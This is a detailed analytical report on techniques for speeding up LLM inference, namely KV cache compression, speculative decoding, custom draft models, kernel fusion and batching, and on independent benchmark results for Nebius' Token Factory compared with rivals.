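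On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, removing tokens cut memory traffic by a factor of 3.8, and removing heads cut it by a further factor of 1.1. All the techniques together cut memory traffic tenfold across 30 tests, most of them on Google's older model BERT, with almost no loss of accuracy.

These results don't transfer directly to Token Factory. The models were tiny by current standards, and the GPT-2 inputs had about 1,000 tokens. After removing tokens, Wang and colleagues retrained each model for an average of two hours to recover its accuracy. In simulation, a special chip they designed for SpAtten ran attention 162 times as fast as a GPU of the time, but removing two-thirds of the tokens on ordinary hardware made BERT run at most 2.3 times as fast.

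### The cache for one long prompt

The KV cache is the most valuable thing to leave out or shrink in current models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel) needs about 33 gigabytes, almost as much as the model's weights at four bits. The GPU has to read both the weights and the cache for every new token, so with 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the cache lowers this user's maximum speed from 137 tokens per second to 71. Storing the cache in NVFP4 would reduce it to about 9 gigabytes and raise the maximum to about 109 tokens per second.

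NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports that an NVFP4 cache takes up to 50% less memory than an eight-bit one and reduces accuracy by less than 1%, including on long inputs. The saving is closer to 44% when the stored scale factors are included. Researchers have compressed the cache further with a method called TurboQuant. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) reports that it had no effect on quality at 3.5 bits per number and only a slight effect at 2.5.

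Keys are hard to compress because some contain large constant offsets that take up most of the quantization grid, so several methods subtract an average from the keys before rounding. The GPU also has to unpack the cache at every decode step, which cancels out some of the time saved. RotateKV, another method in the same overview, reduced peak memory by a factor of almost four at two bits but made decoding only 2.3 times as fast.

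The alternative is to delete tokens from the cache, much as SpAtten does. SnapKV, a common method, keeps the parts of the prompt that the last few tokens attend to. In tests from *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), the score for summarizing government reports fell from 33.2 with the full cache to 30.9 when SnapKV kept half of it and 24.1 when it kept a tenth.

Averages like these can hide serious failures. In *RAVEL-KV*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) compressed the cache for 1,331 requests to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using four methods at five compression levels. In 16% of the combinations, the answer lost more quality than their limit allowed. Had they known the best setting for each request in advance, they could have dropped 94% of the tokens without any such failures. A server doesn't have that information, so it has to predict which requests can tolerate the compression.

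Code is especially sensitive to cache compression, since losing one function name can break a program. *VeriCache* (2026) describes a model that had to add a feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. The model wrote correct code with the full cache, but when the cache was compressed to a quarter of its size, the code went clearly wrong after about 200 lines.

### Why compression often fails in production

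In June 2026, Song Han's group argued in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that many methods for deleting cached tokens can't work properly in real serving systems, even when they choose the right tokens. The paper identifies two obstacles.

The most common way to choose tokens is by how much attention they have received. But production systems use FlashAttention, GPU code that computes attention in small pieces in the chip's fast memory and never writes the full table of attention weights to main memory. Methods that rely on those weights therefore can't read them. Switching to slower code that saves the table would lose much of the speed these methods were meant to gain. SpAtten's running totals require the same weights, which its special chip could provide.

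The other obstacle is that serving software such as vLLM divides the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens and can reuse a block only when all its tokens have been deleted. Mao and colleagues give the example of deleting 14,400 tokens from a cache of 16,000 stored in 1,000 blocks. They conclude that the system recovers almost no memory, because the remaining 1,600 tokens are spread over almost every block. That is slightly exaggerated. If the remaining tokens were scattered at random, about 18% of the blocks would be empty, so deleting 90% of the tokens would free about 18% of the memory.

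R-KV, a leading method for reasoning models, achieved 90% savings in its developers' tests, but those tests used one continuous stretch of memory, outside vLLM. *RoCoKV* (2026) also states that gains from cache compression tend to shrink in production software, and that scoring and deleting tokens takes time.

Mao and colleagues propose a method called TriAttention as a remedy. Models mark a token's position by rotating its queries (lists of numbers used to find relevant keys) and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Before this rotation, the queries and keys follow stable patterns, which TriAttention uses to predict which tokens the model will need later, without needing the attention weights. About every 128 tokens, it also moves the remaining entries together so that whole blocks become empty. It can either slide all of them forward in order or move only the newest ones into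 the gaps. The second option requires less copying, but the system must keep track of the scrambled order.

In a comparison on competition mathematics, each method could keep 2,048 tokens for the two AIME tests, a sixteenth of the length of the longest answers, and 512 tokens for MATH 500.

| Test | Full cache | TriAttention | SnapKV | R-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 42.1% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
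| AIME 2025 | 40.8% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| MATH 500 | 69.6% | 56.0% | 49.2% | 46.4% |

TriAttention did better than the others but still much worse than the full cache. With 3,072 tokens in the cache, however, it matched the full cache on AIME 2025 and produced 2.5 times as many tokens per second. Mao and colleagues also report 10.7 times less cache memory, but that is the ratio of 32,768 tokens to 3,072, so shorter answers would save less. The comparison used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and AIME has only two 15-question papers a year. These results don't establish whether the method would work as well on a long contract, where an unremarkable clause may become important only at the end.

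Some developers now avoid the problem by designing models that need less cache. Qwen3.8 has 92 layers, but only 23 use full attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text gets. The part of the cache that grows with the text is therefore a quarter of the size it would be if every layer used full attention, and the model was trained this way from the start. DeepSeek-V4 also has a form of sparse attention built in, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). On models like these, Eigen's engineers probably spend less time choosing tokens to delete than writing code that runs the unusual layers quickly.

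## How do speculative decoding and custom GPU code speed up answers?

Compression reduces the data a GPU fetches for each token, while speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each fetch. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all. Writing four tokens normally takes the large model four passes, but it can check four guesses in one pass because the guessed text already exists, as a prompt does during prefill. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) that a large model can score a short draft in about the time it needs to generate one token.

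### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe these steps:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens one at a time. The server keeps the probability q that the draft model gave each one.
2. The large model runs once on the text so far plus the guesses, which gives its own probability p for each guess.
3. The server goes through the guesses in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q).
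4. At the first rejection, the server discards that guess and all later ones and picks a replacement. If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token from the large model.

Each pass therefore produces between one and γ + 1 tokens. The server picks a replacement only from tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to p − q. Suppose the next word is a colour:

| Token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Chosen as replacement | Total |
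|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "red" too often, so the server accepts it only five times in seven. It accepts "blue" and "green" whenever the draft model proposes them. The replacements for each rejected "red" supply the rest, so the totals equal the large model's own probabilities. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of models, so a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of answers.

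The proof concerns probabilities, and the exact wording can still differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, turned off random sampling and still got different answers with and without speculation. Even without speculation, the average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens depending on the batch size, because GPUs round slightly differently when they do the same sums in another order. The guarantee also applies only to the model the server runs, as vLLM's *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (2026) makes clear. If that is a four-bit version, speculative decoding does not restore any accuracy lost in the rounding to four bits.

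### How much time it saves

The share of guesses that the server accepts is the acceptance rate, α. In the colour example it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If every guess has the same independent chance, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

because the server reaches each further token only if it accepted all the guesses before it. With four guesses, this gives about 2.3 tokens at α = 0.6 and 3.4 at α = 0.8.

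Drafting takes time too. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is the number above divided by 1 + γc. For four guesses:

| Cost of one draft step (c) | Speedup at α = 0.6 | Speedup at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 3.36 |
| 0.05 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| 0.125 | 1.54 | 2.24 |
| 0.375 | 0.92 | 1.34 |

Liu and colleagues report that a 1-billion-parameter draft model took about 12.5% as long per step as Llama 3 70B, while a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model took an estimated 37.5% as long as Qwen3-8B. When the main model is small, its draft model can be too slow to be worth using, even if its predictions are fairly accurate.

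Longer drafts help only when the guesses are good. At c = 0.05, going from four guesses to eight raises the speedup from 2.80 to 3.09 at α = 0.8 but lowers it from 1.92 to 1.77 at α = 0.6.

In practice, acceptance rates vary widely with the draft model's confidence. In *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, Le, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a large model accepted 95.6% of the guesses its draft model was at least 90% sure of, and 7.3% of those it was least sure of. They gave the draft model extra computation on the doubtful tokens, in parallel with its normal work, which increased the speedup by 3.5% to 9.2% on average.

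### EAGLE

Early systems used a smaller model from the same family as the draft model. Many large models have no smaller version, and a separate draft model needs its own KV cache. EAGLE, now the most common method, adds a small network, usually a single layer, that takes the large model's intermediate results as input. Because the large model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text, the small network can guess the next tokens well with little compute. Draft models are usually 1% to 5% of the size of the large model, according to *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026).

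EAGLE-3, the 2025 version, combines intermediate results from several layers. It is also trained on its own guesses, because in use each guess builds on earlier ones that may be wrong. Some developers now release models with a similar built-in component, called multi-token prediction. Another method needs no training. The server looks for a repeated phrase and copies what followed it last time. Liu and colleagues found that this outperformed EAGLE on code editing with two 8-billion-parameter models, since most of the code stays the same after an edit.

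vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* describes an update from May 2026. As EAGLE-3 guessed further ahead, it paid more and more attention to its own guesses and less to the start of the text. EAGLE 3.1 rescales the intermediate results so that they don't grow with each step. On long inputs, the large model accepted up to twice as many tokens in a row.

### Why busy servers gain less

The vLLM test of EAGLE 3.1 ran a four-bit version of Kimi K2.6 on four GB200 GPUs, with coding tasks and three guesses per pass. Speculation made each user's output 2.03 times as fast with one request at a time, 1.71 times as fast with four and 1.66 times as fast with 16.

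Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the GPU fetches weights. With four guesses per user, the large model processes five tokens per user in each pass, so the chip in the first section's batching example reaches its arithmetic limit at about 50 users instead of 250. Beyond that point, each rejected guess slows down other users' answers.

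The table shows the effect for Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, with four guesses and α = 0.8. It leaves out drafting and the KV cache, and treats that chip as if it had enough memory for the model.

| Users | Tokens per second for each user, without speculation | With speculation | Total tokens per second, without speculation | With speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 96 | 29 | 96 |
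| 50 | 29 | 96 | 1,430 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 29 | 48 | 2,860 | 4,800 |
| 250 | 29 | 19 | 7,140 | 4,800 |

The two methods break even at about 168 users, but on real hardware this point varies widely. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast on school mathematics with one request, and still 1.21 times as fast with 128 at once. In *AgentSpec* (2026), EAGLE-3 made a coding agent more than 2.5 times as fast with one request but slower than ordinary decoding with more than 32. *JS²* (2026) reports that under a high enough load even a single guess per pass slows the server down, and that weaker GPUs reach this point at lower loads.

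The speedup depends heavily on how many guessed tokens the large model has to check. *ChainFlow* (2026) tested a method that sends 33 alternative tokens per request to the large model. The method was 1.85 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one request, but less than half as fast with 128 requests at once. EAGLE-3, which checks far fewer tokens, was faster than ordinary decoding at every load in the same test. A server can therefore use long drafts when it has few requests, and shorten them or stop drafting when it has many.

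Speculative decoding may keep more of its speed gain on long prompts, because the GPU reads each user's KV cache once per pass, however many guesses it checks. But the guesses also take up space in the cache, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, and a full server could have used that space for another user.

### Nebius' Custom Speculator Training

A draft model trained on general conversation may predict poorly when a product mostly writes database queries or one company's forms. Custom Speculator Training, which Nebius launched on 25 June 2026, lets customers train a draft model on their own traffic. Nebius' *Train the draft model for your workload* recommends custom training for products with steady, repetitive traffic and advises teams with a first prototype to stay with a general draft model.

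The customer can prepare its data in Data Lab or upload a finished dataset. For customers with too few logs, Nebius supplies free synthetic data for six leading open models. When a customer starts a job from a program, Nebius' *custom-speculator* accepts only text that the customer has already converted into tokens. The answers in the data should come from the model that the draft model will speed up, because the draft model has to predict that model's answers. A customer's logs meet this condition if that model generated the answers in them.

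Customers can choose between a standard EAGLE-3 design, which also runs on vLLM elsewhere, and Nebius' optimized version, which runs only on Token Factory. The optimized version may be faster, but a customer who chooses it would need a new draft model after moving to another provider.

The finished draft model runs next to the large model on a dedicated endpoint, and Nebius' engineers review the first deployment before it gets live traffic. The customer then tracks acceptance, speed and response times, and retrains the draft model if the traffic changes. Nebius advises against drafting too far ahead. In its example, seven guesses give an acceptance figure of about 3.86, and cutting them to three or four usually improves throughput. If 3.86 is the number of tokens per pass, the formula gives an α of about 0.78. Four guesses would then still give 3.2 tokens per pass, and the large model would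 check five positions instead of eight.

Nebius' documentation covers draft models for supported base models but doesn't mention fine-tuned models. This omission could matter because fine-tuning changes what the large model writes and probably makes an existing draft model less accurate at predicting that output.

#### LK losses

Draft models are usually trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far their probabilities (q) are from the large model's (p). A draft model with a fiftieth of the parameters can't match the large model exactly, and the KL divergence penalizes it heavily for giving a possible token almost no probability, even if that token is rare. But rare tokens hardly affect the acceptance rate, because it is Σ min(p, q).

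Samarin and colleagues, who work at Nebius, illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The overlap, which equals the acceptance rate, was 50.2% when they minimized the KL divergence and 60.2% when they maximized the overlap directly.

Direct maximization works badly for a new draft model, though. Such a model spreads its probability over more than 100,000 tokens, so a small change to its parameters barely affects the overlap and training has little to go on. One of the paper's two LK losses, −log α, corrects for this by making the updates larger when α is small. The other is a mixture:

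loss = λ × KL + (1 − λ) × (1 − α), where λ = e^(−3α)

At α = 0 the mixture is pure KL. At α = 0.8 KL has a weight of 9%, and training mostly improves acceptance directly. The table compares the mixture with pure KL when the models sample answers at the standard randomness setting (a "temperature" of 1). The figures are average tokens per pass with seven guesses, across tests of chat, coding and school mathematics.

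| Large model | KL | LK mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.50 | 4.66 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.46 | 2.65 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.77 | 4.08 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.43 | 4.68 | 5.6% |

When the models always chose the most likely token, the gains were only 0.5% to 1.8%. Samarin and colleagues measured speed with one request at a time, where speculation helps most. On Qwen3-235B, the LK draft model was 6% to 8% faster than the KL one, about as much as expected from its longer accepted drafts. On GPT-OSS-120B, it was 23% to 26% faster but produced only 7.7% more tokens per pass, so something else probably differed between those runs.

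These tests compare loss functions on the same general data, so they give little indication of how much a customer gains from training on its own traffic. Nebius' *Custom Speculator Training* gives no general figure, but Nebius offers to estimate the gain from a sample of the customer's data. Better-matched data can matter more than the loss function. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *SpecForge* (2026), a draft model for Llama 3.1 trained on 320,000 mostly general conversations averaged 2.82 tokens per pass on a mathematics test. Training on 1.4 million conversations with much more mathematics and code raised this to 3.48, a 23% gain, although the larger quantity of data must have helped too.

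Training a draft model needn't be expensive for a large customer. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* reports that training one for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, took 1,500 GPU hours on H200s. That would cost about $3,700 at the $2.49 an hour Lamba paid for an H100, an older chip. The draft model raised throughput by over 60% with one request at a time and by 26% with 16.

The launch came 15 days after Nebius closed the purchase of Eigen AI, but Nebius credits its own research team, which had published LK losses in February. The launch is therefore weak evidence of progress on the integration.

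### Eigen and SpecBundle

Before the purchase, Eigen was one of four companies that helped the SpecForge team produce SpecBundle, a free collection of EAGLE-3 draft models for Llama, Qwen, Kimi and other families. SpecForge is the open-source software used to train them. LMSYS's *SpecBundle & SpecForge v0.2* lists two Eigen employees, Xiaomin Dong and Jinglei Cheng, among 20 contributors, and Dong is also a co-author of the SpecForge paper. Neither source specifies which parts of the work they did.

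Li and colleagues tested the draft models on H200 GPUs with 16 requests at once, or eight for the smallest model, and reported the best result from several settings. The largest speedup was 4.48 times, for Llama 4 Scout on a coding test. The biggest models gained less, with speedups of 1.47 to 2.38 times for Qwen3-235B and 1.24 to 2.08 times for Kimi K2. On one mathematics test, Qwen3-235B ran 1.39 times as fast with an older public draft model and 2.38 times as fast with the SpecBundle one. Some of the paper's other comparisons are unreliable, because three throughput figures for Llama 4 Scout with an older draft model are identical to those for Llama 3.3 70B with the new one, which is almost certainly a copying error.

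The project has since moved on. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* lists eleven more draft models, and Eigen isn't named as the provider of any of them. Some use newer methods that predict a whole block of tokens at once:

| Large model | Draft method | Hardware | Best speedup with one request | Range under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Domino, blocks of 8 | 2 A100s | 4.60 | 1.48 to 2.11 with 32 requests |
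| Kimi K3 | DSpark | 8 B300s | 3.14 | 1.37 to 2.36 with 16 requests |

Custom Speculator Training offered only EAGLE-3 designs at launch, so it may already be behind the best public methods. SpecForge now also supports LK losses, which lets Nebius's competitors use them for free.

### Kernels

In their partnership announcement, Nebius and Eigen also listed custom kernels, continuous batching and ways of splitting mixture-of-experts models across GPUs. Each kernel runs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers can write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, which gives them detailed control over the chip's memory, or in Triton, a simpler language that leaves more of those details to a compiler. Modular's *Kernel optimization tools* notes that most teams no longer write raw CUDA from scratch. A specialist like Eigen might still do so when a new model has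 an operation that existing code runs slowly.

Kernel fusion combines several operations into one kernel. If one kernel rescales a layer's results and the next rounds them to four bits, the GPU writes the rescaled numbers to its main memory and reads them back. A fused kernel does both steps at once and keeps the rescaled numbers on the processor.

Fusion reduces unnecessary memory traffic and kernel start-up delays. Llama 3 70B carries 8,192 numbers per token between layers. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one unnecessary write and read moves 3.3 gigabytes, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds at 4.8 terabytes per second. Removing one such round trip from each of the 80 layers would save about 55 milliseconds. During decode, these transfers are tiny, but each kernel still takes time to start. If a model used 800 kernels per token and each took two microseconds to start, that would add 1.6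 milliseconds to the 7.3 milliseconds the GPU needs to read the four-bit weights.

In *SGLang for gpt-oss* (2025), LMSYS reports merging the step that rescales results with the one that adds up partial results from several GPUs, and merging writes to the KV cache with the rotation that marks each token's position. On DeepSeek V3.2, vLLM reports that similar work helped cut the time per token by up to 17% with 128,000 tokens of context. But in vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), one such merge in MiniMax M3 helped less as traffic grew, because the start-up overhead was spread over more tokens.

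Quantization also depends on fused kernels, because the multiplication kernel has to expand the four-bit weights to 16 bits as it uses them. If a separate kernel expanded them first and wrote them back to memory, the GPU would still have to read the 16-bit weights.

### Continuous batching and expert parallelism

In simple batching, the server starts a group of requests together and waits for all of them to finish. If four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the server reserves four slots for 1,000 steps each but uses only 1,600 of those 4,000 steps, or 40%. With continuous batching, a new request takes over a slot as soon as an answer ends, so each fetch of the weights serves more users.

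It also means that the operator doesn't fix the batch size. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that in software such as vLLM, the batch size depends on the traffic and the scheduler. Speculative decoding can therefore speed up an endpoint when traffic is light and slow it down when traffic is heavy.

Large mixture-of-experts models need to run on several GPUs because they don't fit on one. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and takes up about 575 gigabytes. With expert parallelism, each of eight GPUs holds 48 of a layer's experts, and the server sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. This removes the limit on memory capacity and divides the work of reading the weights, but it adds traffic between GPUs in every mixture-of-experts layer. If many tokens need experts on the same GPU, the other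 GPUs have to wait for it.

The alternative is tensor parallelism, which gives every GPU a slice of each matrix. This always divides the work evenly, but the GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer. The best mix depends on the model, the traffic and the connections between the chips, so engineers usually find it by testing. For example, AMD's benchmark settings for MiniMax-M2.5 try both methods on four and on eight GPUs.

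### Speed for one user or throughput for all

A provider can run the same model on the same GPUs with small batches and fast answers, or with large batches and slower ones. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* compares chips at a fixed speed per user. When each user receives 50 tokens per second, a B200 processes 44,489 tokens per second. Baseten's *How we made the fastest GPT-OSS on NVIDIA GPUs 60% faster* describes a setup with much faster answers, which requires small batches. Adding EAGLE-3 raised the same model's output speed for each user from about 400 to 650 tokens per second.

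| Method | Output speed for one user | Throughput for all |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, few users | Large gain | Large gain |
| Speculative decoding, many users | Small gain or a loss | Small gain or a loss |
| Kernel fusion | Gain, often largest with few users | Gain, often smaller under heavy load |
| Continuous batching | Often slightly lower, but less waiting to start | Large gain |
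| Expert parallelism | Gain if the GPUs have fast connections | Gain if the experts get similar amounts of work |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using speculative decoding for speed and batching for throughput, and never combining them. That is too strict, since vLLM and LMSYS both measured useful gains with 16 or more requests. Speculation can also raise throughput when customers require a minimum speed. If every user in the Llama example needs 45 tokens per second, the chip can serve 100 people at that speed with speculation and none without it.

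Customers with dedicated endpoints pay by the hour, so every additional token from the same hardware lowers their cost per token. They should test a draft model during their busiest hour, since a test with a single user would overstate its benefit.

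## How fast, accurate and reliable is the service in independent tests?

Most of the independent evidence about Token Factory's performance comes from Artificial Analysis, the testing company that Nebius cited for Eigen's speed records. Its tests measure the performance one customer gets on a shared endpoint, not total throughput, so a provider can look slow because each of its chips is serving many people at once.

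### How Artificial Analysis tests providers

Artificial Analysis sends the same prompts to all the providers of a model every six hours. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes four workloads. Three are single requests with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of input. The fourth is an agent session, in which the model works on a task over several turns and calls outside tools. The company sends requests concurrently, as a busy application would. For each workload, it takes the median of each run and averages these medians over the past five days. The published figure weights the workloads equally.

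| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
| Output speed | Output tokens, including the model's reasoning, divided by the time from sending the request to receiving the last token |
| Time to first answer token | The wait until the answer itself begins, including any time the model spends reasoning |
| Time per task | The output tokens an average task in the company's intelligence tests takes, divided by output speed |
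| Cost per task | The price of the same tasks, counting new input, cached input and output |
| Endpoint accuracy | The score on three tests, as a percentage of what the testers' own copy of the model scores |
| Error rate | The share of requests in the past five days that failed on the provider's side, including rate limits and timeouts |

According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis calculates time per task rather than measuring it directly. The figure excludes the time that outside tools take to run.

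The definition of output speed changed on 3 November 2026. Timing used to start when the first piece of the response arrived, but it now includes the wait before that. If an endpoint is silent for one second and then sends 1,000 tokens in two seconds, its speed is 500 tokens per second under the old definition and 333 under the new one. A failed request now also counts as a speed of zero. Speeds from spring and autumn 2026 are therefore not comparable.

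Providers have an incentive to treat the testers' requests better than everyone else's. The testing company's rules forbid this, including running test traffic in smaller batches. The company repeats tests through ordinary accounts that providers don't know about, and it can remove or publicly name a provider that cheats.

### How a customer's own traffic may differ

The tests cover only shared endpoints that charge by the token. A dedicated endpoint has its own GPUs and traffic, and perhaps a draft model trained on the customer's text, so its speed could be much higher or lower than the figures below.

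Speed also depends on the type and length of the prompt. In the March 2026 figures that Nebius published, Eigen's version of Qwen3 Coder 480B generated 374 tokens per second on coding prompts of 1,000 tokens and 244 on general prompts of 10,000 tokens. Code is relatively predictable, which helps speculative decoding, and a short prompt leaves less cache to read. Agents that send nearly the same text at every step may get different speeds, depending on how much of that text the provider keeps in its cache.

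All the test requests come from one Google data centre region in the central United States. A European customer's requests take a different route, and Nebius may process them in another region. This could add a noticeable delay to a short chatbot reply, but it hardly matters when a model reasons for a minute before answering. Five-day averages also hide daily patterns, so an endpoint can have a good average but be slow every weekday morning, when all of a customer's users might be using it.

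Measuring throughput requires control of the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports that one of these AMD chips, using vLLM, processes 38,497 tokens per second in total when the speed for each user is held at 50 tokens per second. No comparable figure exists for Token Factory.

### The speed records of March 2026

Nebius reported 23 first places for Eigen's own endpoints on 13 March. The fastest was GPT-OSS-120B, at 911 tokens per second. The listings cover 17 models, since six appear twice with different reasoning settings. For two of the Llama models, Nebius gave only the speed on the short coding test.

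Nebius's claim that Eigen ranked first on GPT-OSS-120B is hard to reconcile with other results from Artificial Analysis. In *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers the model's low reasoning setting, Cerebras led on 4 April with 1,652 tokens per second, followed by Eigen with 681 and SambaNova with 679. On 7 March, Artificial Analysis listed times of 1.48 seconds for Cerebras and 5.29 seconds for Eigen at the high setting, which appear to be total response times. Cerebras and SambaNova both design their own chips, so Eigen may well have been the fastest provider using GPUs, but Nebius didn't limit its claim to GPU providers.

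Eigen's speed on GPT-OSS-120B had fallen to 638 tokens per second by 7 June, three days before Nebius completed the purchase, according to Artificial Analysis' *Eigen AI*. That is 30% less than in March under the same definition of speed. Eigen's other models show no common trend. Qwen3 8B fell from about 350 to 293, Qwen3 Next 80B rose from 322 to 381, and Qwen3 30B stayed at 280. GPT-OSS-120B may have slowed because more people were using it and Eigen was running it in larger batches.

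These were Eigen's endpoints, and a Token Factory customer would have used different ones. For models that combined Eigen's software with Nebius' infrastructure, Nebius claimed only that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 Coder 480B had "consistently ranked among the top three". Even that ranking is difficult to find in the public results. The table shows response times from 7 March, six days before the date of Nebius' figures.

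| Model | Eigen's endpoint | Nebius' endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (high) | 5.29 seconds, 6th of 23 | 12.33 seconds, 16th of 23 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.18 seconds, 4th of 11 | 7.52 seconds, 8th of 11 |

Response time includes the wait before the first token, so a ranking by output speed could look different. But Nebius was also missing from the five fastest providers of GPT-OSS-120B on 4 April. Neither list included any Nebius version of the model except Base, the cheaper and slower one. Nebius may have been counting Eigen's endpoint, if that ran on Nebius' GPUs, or a faster version that the testers didn't list. In either case, an ordinary Token Factory customer in March couldn't assume that GPT-OSS-120B would run at close to Eigen's speed.

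### Nebius' endpoints in late November

On 27 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nebius* had 29 listings covering 22 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, at 47, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. Beam 1.0 was the fastest at 1.5 minutes per task, and Inkling 2 Small was the slowest at 29.4 minutes. The choice of model therefore affects speed far more than the choice of provider usually does.

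Nebius advertised "sub-second latency" when it launched Token Factory. Of the 29 listings, only Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning turned off began its answer in less than a second on average, at 0.83 seconds. The standard isn't fair to reasoning models, because they generate reasoning before they answer. Of the other five listings without reasoning, GLM-5.2 took 1.62 seconds and Gemma 3 27B took 17.73. These averages include very long prompts, and on its product page Nebius makes the sub-second claim specifically for dedicated endpoints, so the claim could still be true for short prompts on those endpoints.

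#### Paying more for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Nebius sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a standard and a FAST version. Comparing them is useful because the model and provider are the same.

| | Standard | FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 16.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Cost per task | $4.74 | $6.54 |
| Time to first answer token | 64.1 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| Failed requests | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Accuracy | 98% | Not tested |

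The FAST version costs 38% more and finishes a task in 37% of the time, but more than a quarter of the requests failed, which makes it unattractive.

How much the 26.7% error rate matters depends on when the failures happened. If they were scattered at random, a customer's software could retry, and each request would need 1.36 attempts on average (1 / 0.733). Even if a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the average task would take about 8.2 minutes, half as long as with the standard version. But a complete outage of 32 hours would produce the same error rate over five days, and retrying wouldn't work until it ended.

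The published rate combines errors, rate limits and timeouts, so it doesn't show which of these happened. The standard version had no failures in the same period, which suggests the problem was in the FAST deployment and not in Nebius' network or account system. A customer who wants the extra speed could send requests to the FAST version first and use the standard one if they fail.

The testers hadn't measured the FAST version's accuracy either. If Nebius compresses that version more heavily, the standard version's 98% doesn't apply to it.

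#### Other failures

Fourteen of Nebius' 29 listings had no failed requests, and six had error rates above 5%. The FAST version of DeepSeek had the highest error rate, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting (7.6%), GLM-5.3 (7.5%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning (7.4%). The simple average over all 29 was 2.9%, or 2.0% without the FAST version.

These rates are higher than the failure rate for single calls, because the testers count an agent session as one request and mark it as failed if any call in it fails. But the session rate is more relevant to someone running agents.

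An error rate of 0.0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest nonzero error rate on Nebius was 0.8%, which would be one failure in about 125 requests. If the testers sent roughly that many to each endpoint, an endpoint with no failures could still have a true error rate of about 2%. The tests therefore can't confirm the 99.9% success rate that Nebius gives for dedicated endpoints, even on listings with no recorded errors.

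Results can also change within days. On 24 November, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reported a 2.6% error rate for Nebius and a 34.5-second wait before the answer began. Three days later, the figures were 0.0% and 8.9 seconds. The testers check this older model only every 18 hours, so a single bad run strongly affects its average.

### Rivals running the same models

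Baseten, an American inference company, is a good comparison because it offers many of the same models. The table also includes the developers' own services. The Nebius results are from 27 November. The others are from Artificial Analysis' pages *Baseten* (4 December), *DeepSeek* (5 December) and *Kimi* (21 November), which covers Moonshot's service. Small differences between services may be due to the different dates.

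| Model | Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nebius | 16.2 | $4.74 | 98% | 0.0% |
| | Baseten | 11.7 | $0.81 | 100% | 2.5% |
| | DeepSeek | 13.9 | $0.60 | 101% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (FAST) | Nebius | 6.0 | $6.54 | Not tested | 26.7% |
| | Baseten | 2.6 | $4.86 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nebius | 14.1 | $4.38 | 99% | 1.7% |
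| | Baseten | 8.7 | $3.26 | 100% | 0.0% |
| | Moonshot | 38.6 | $3.68 | 99% | 5.4% |
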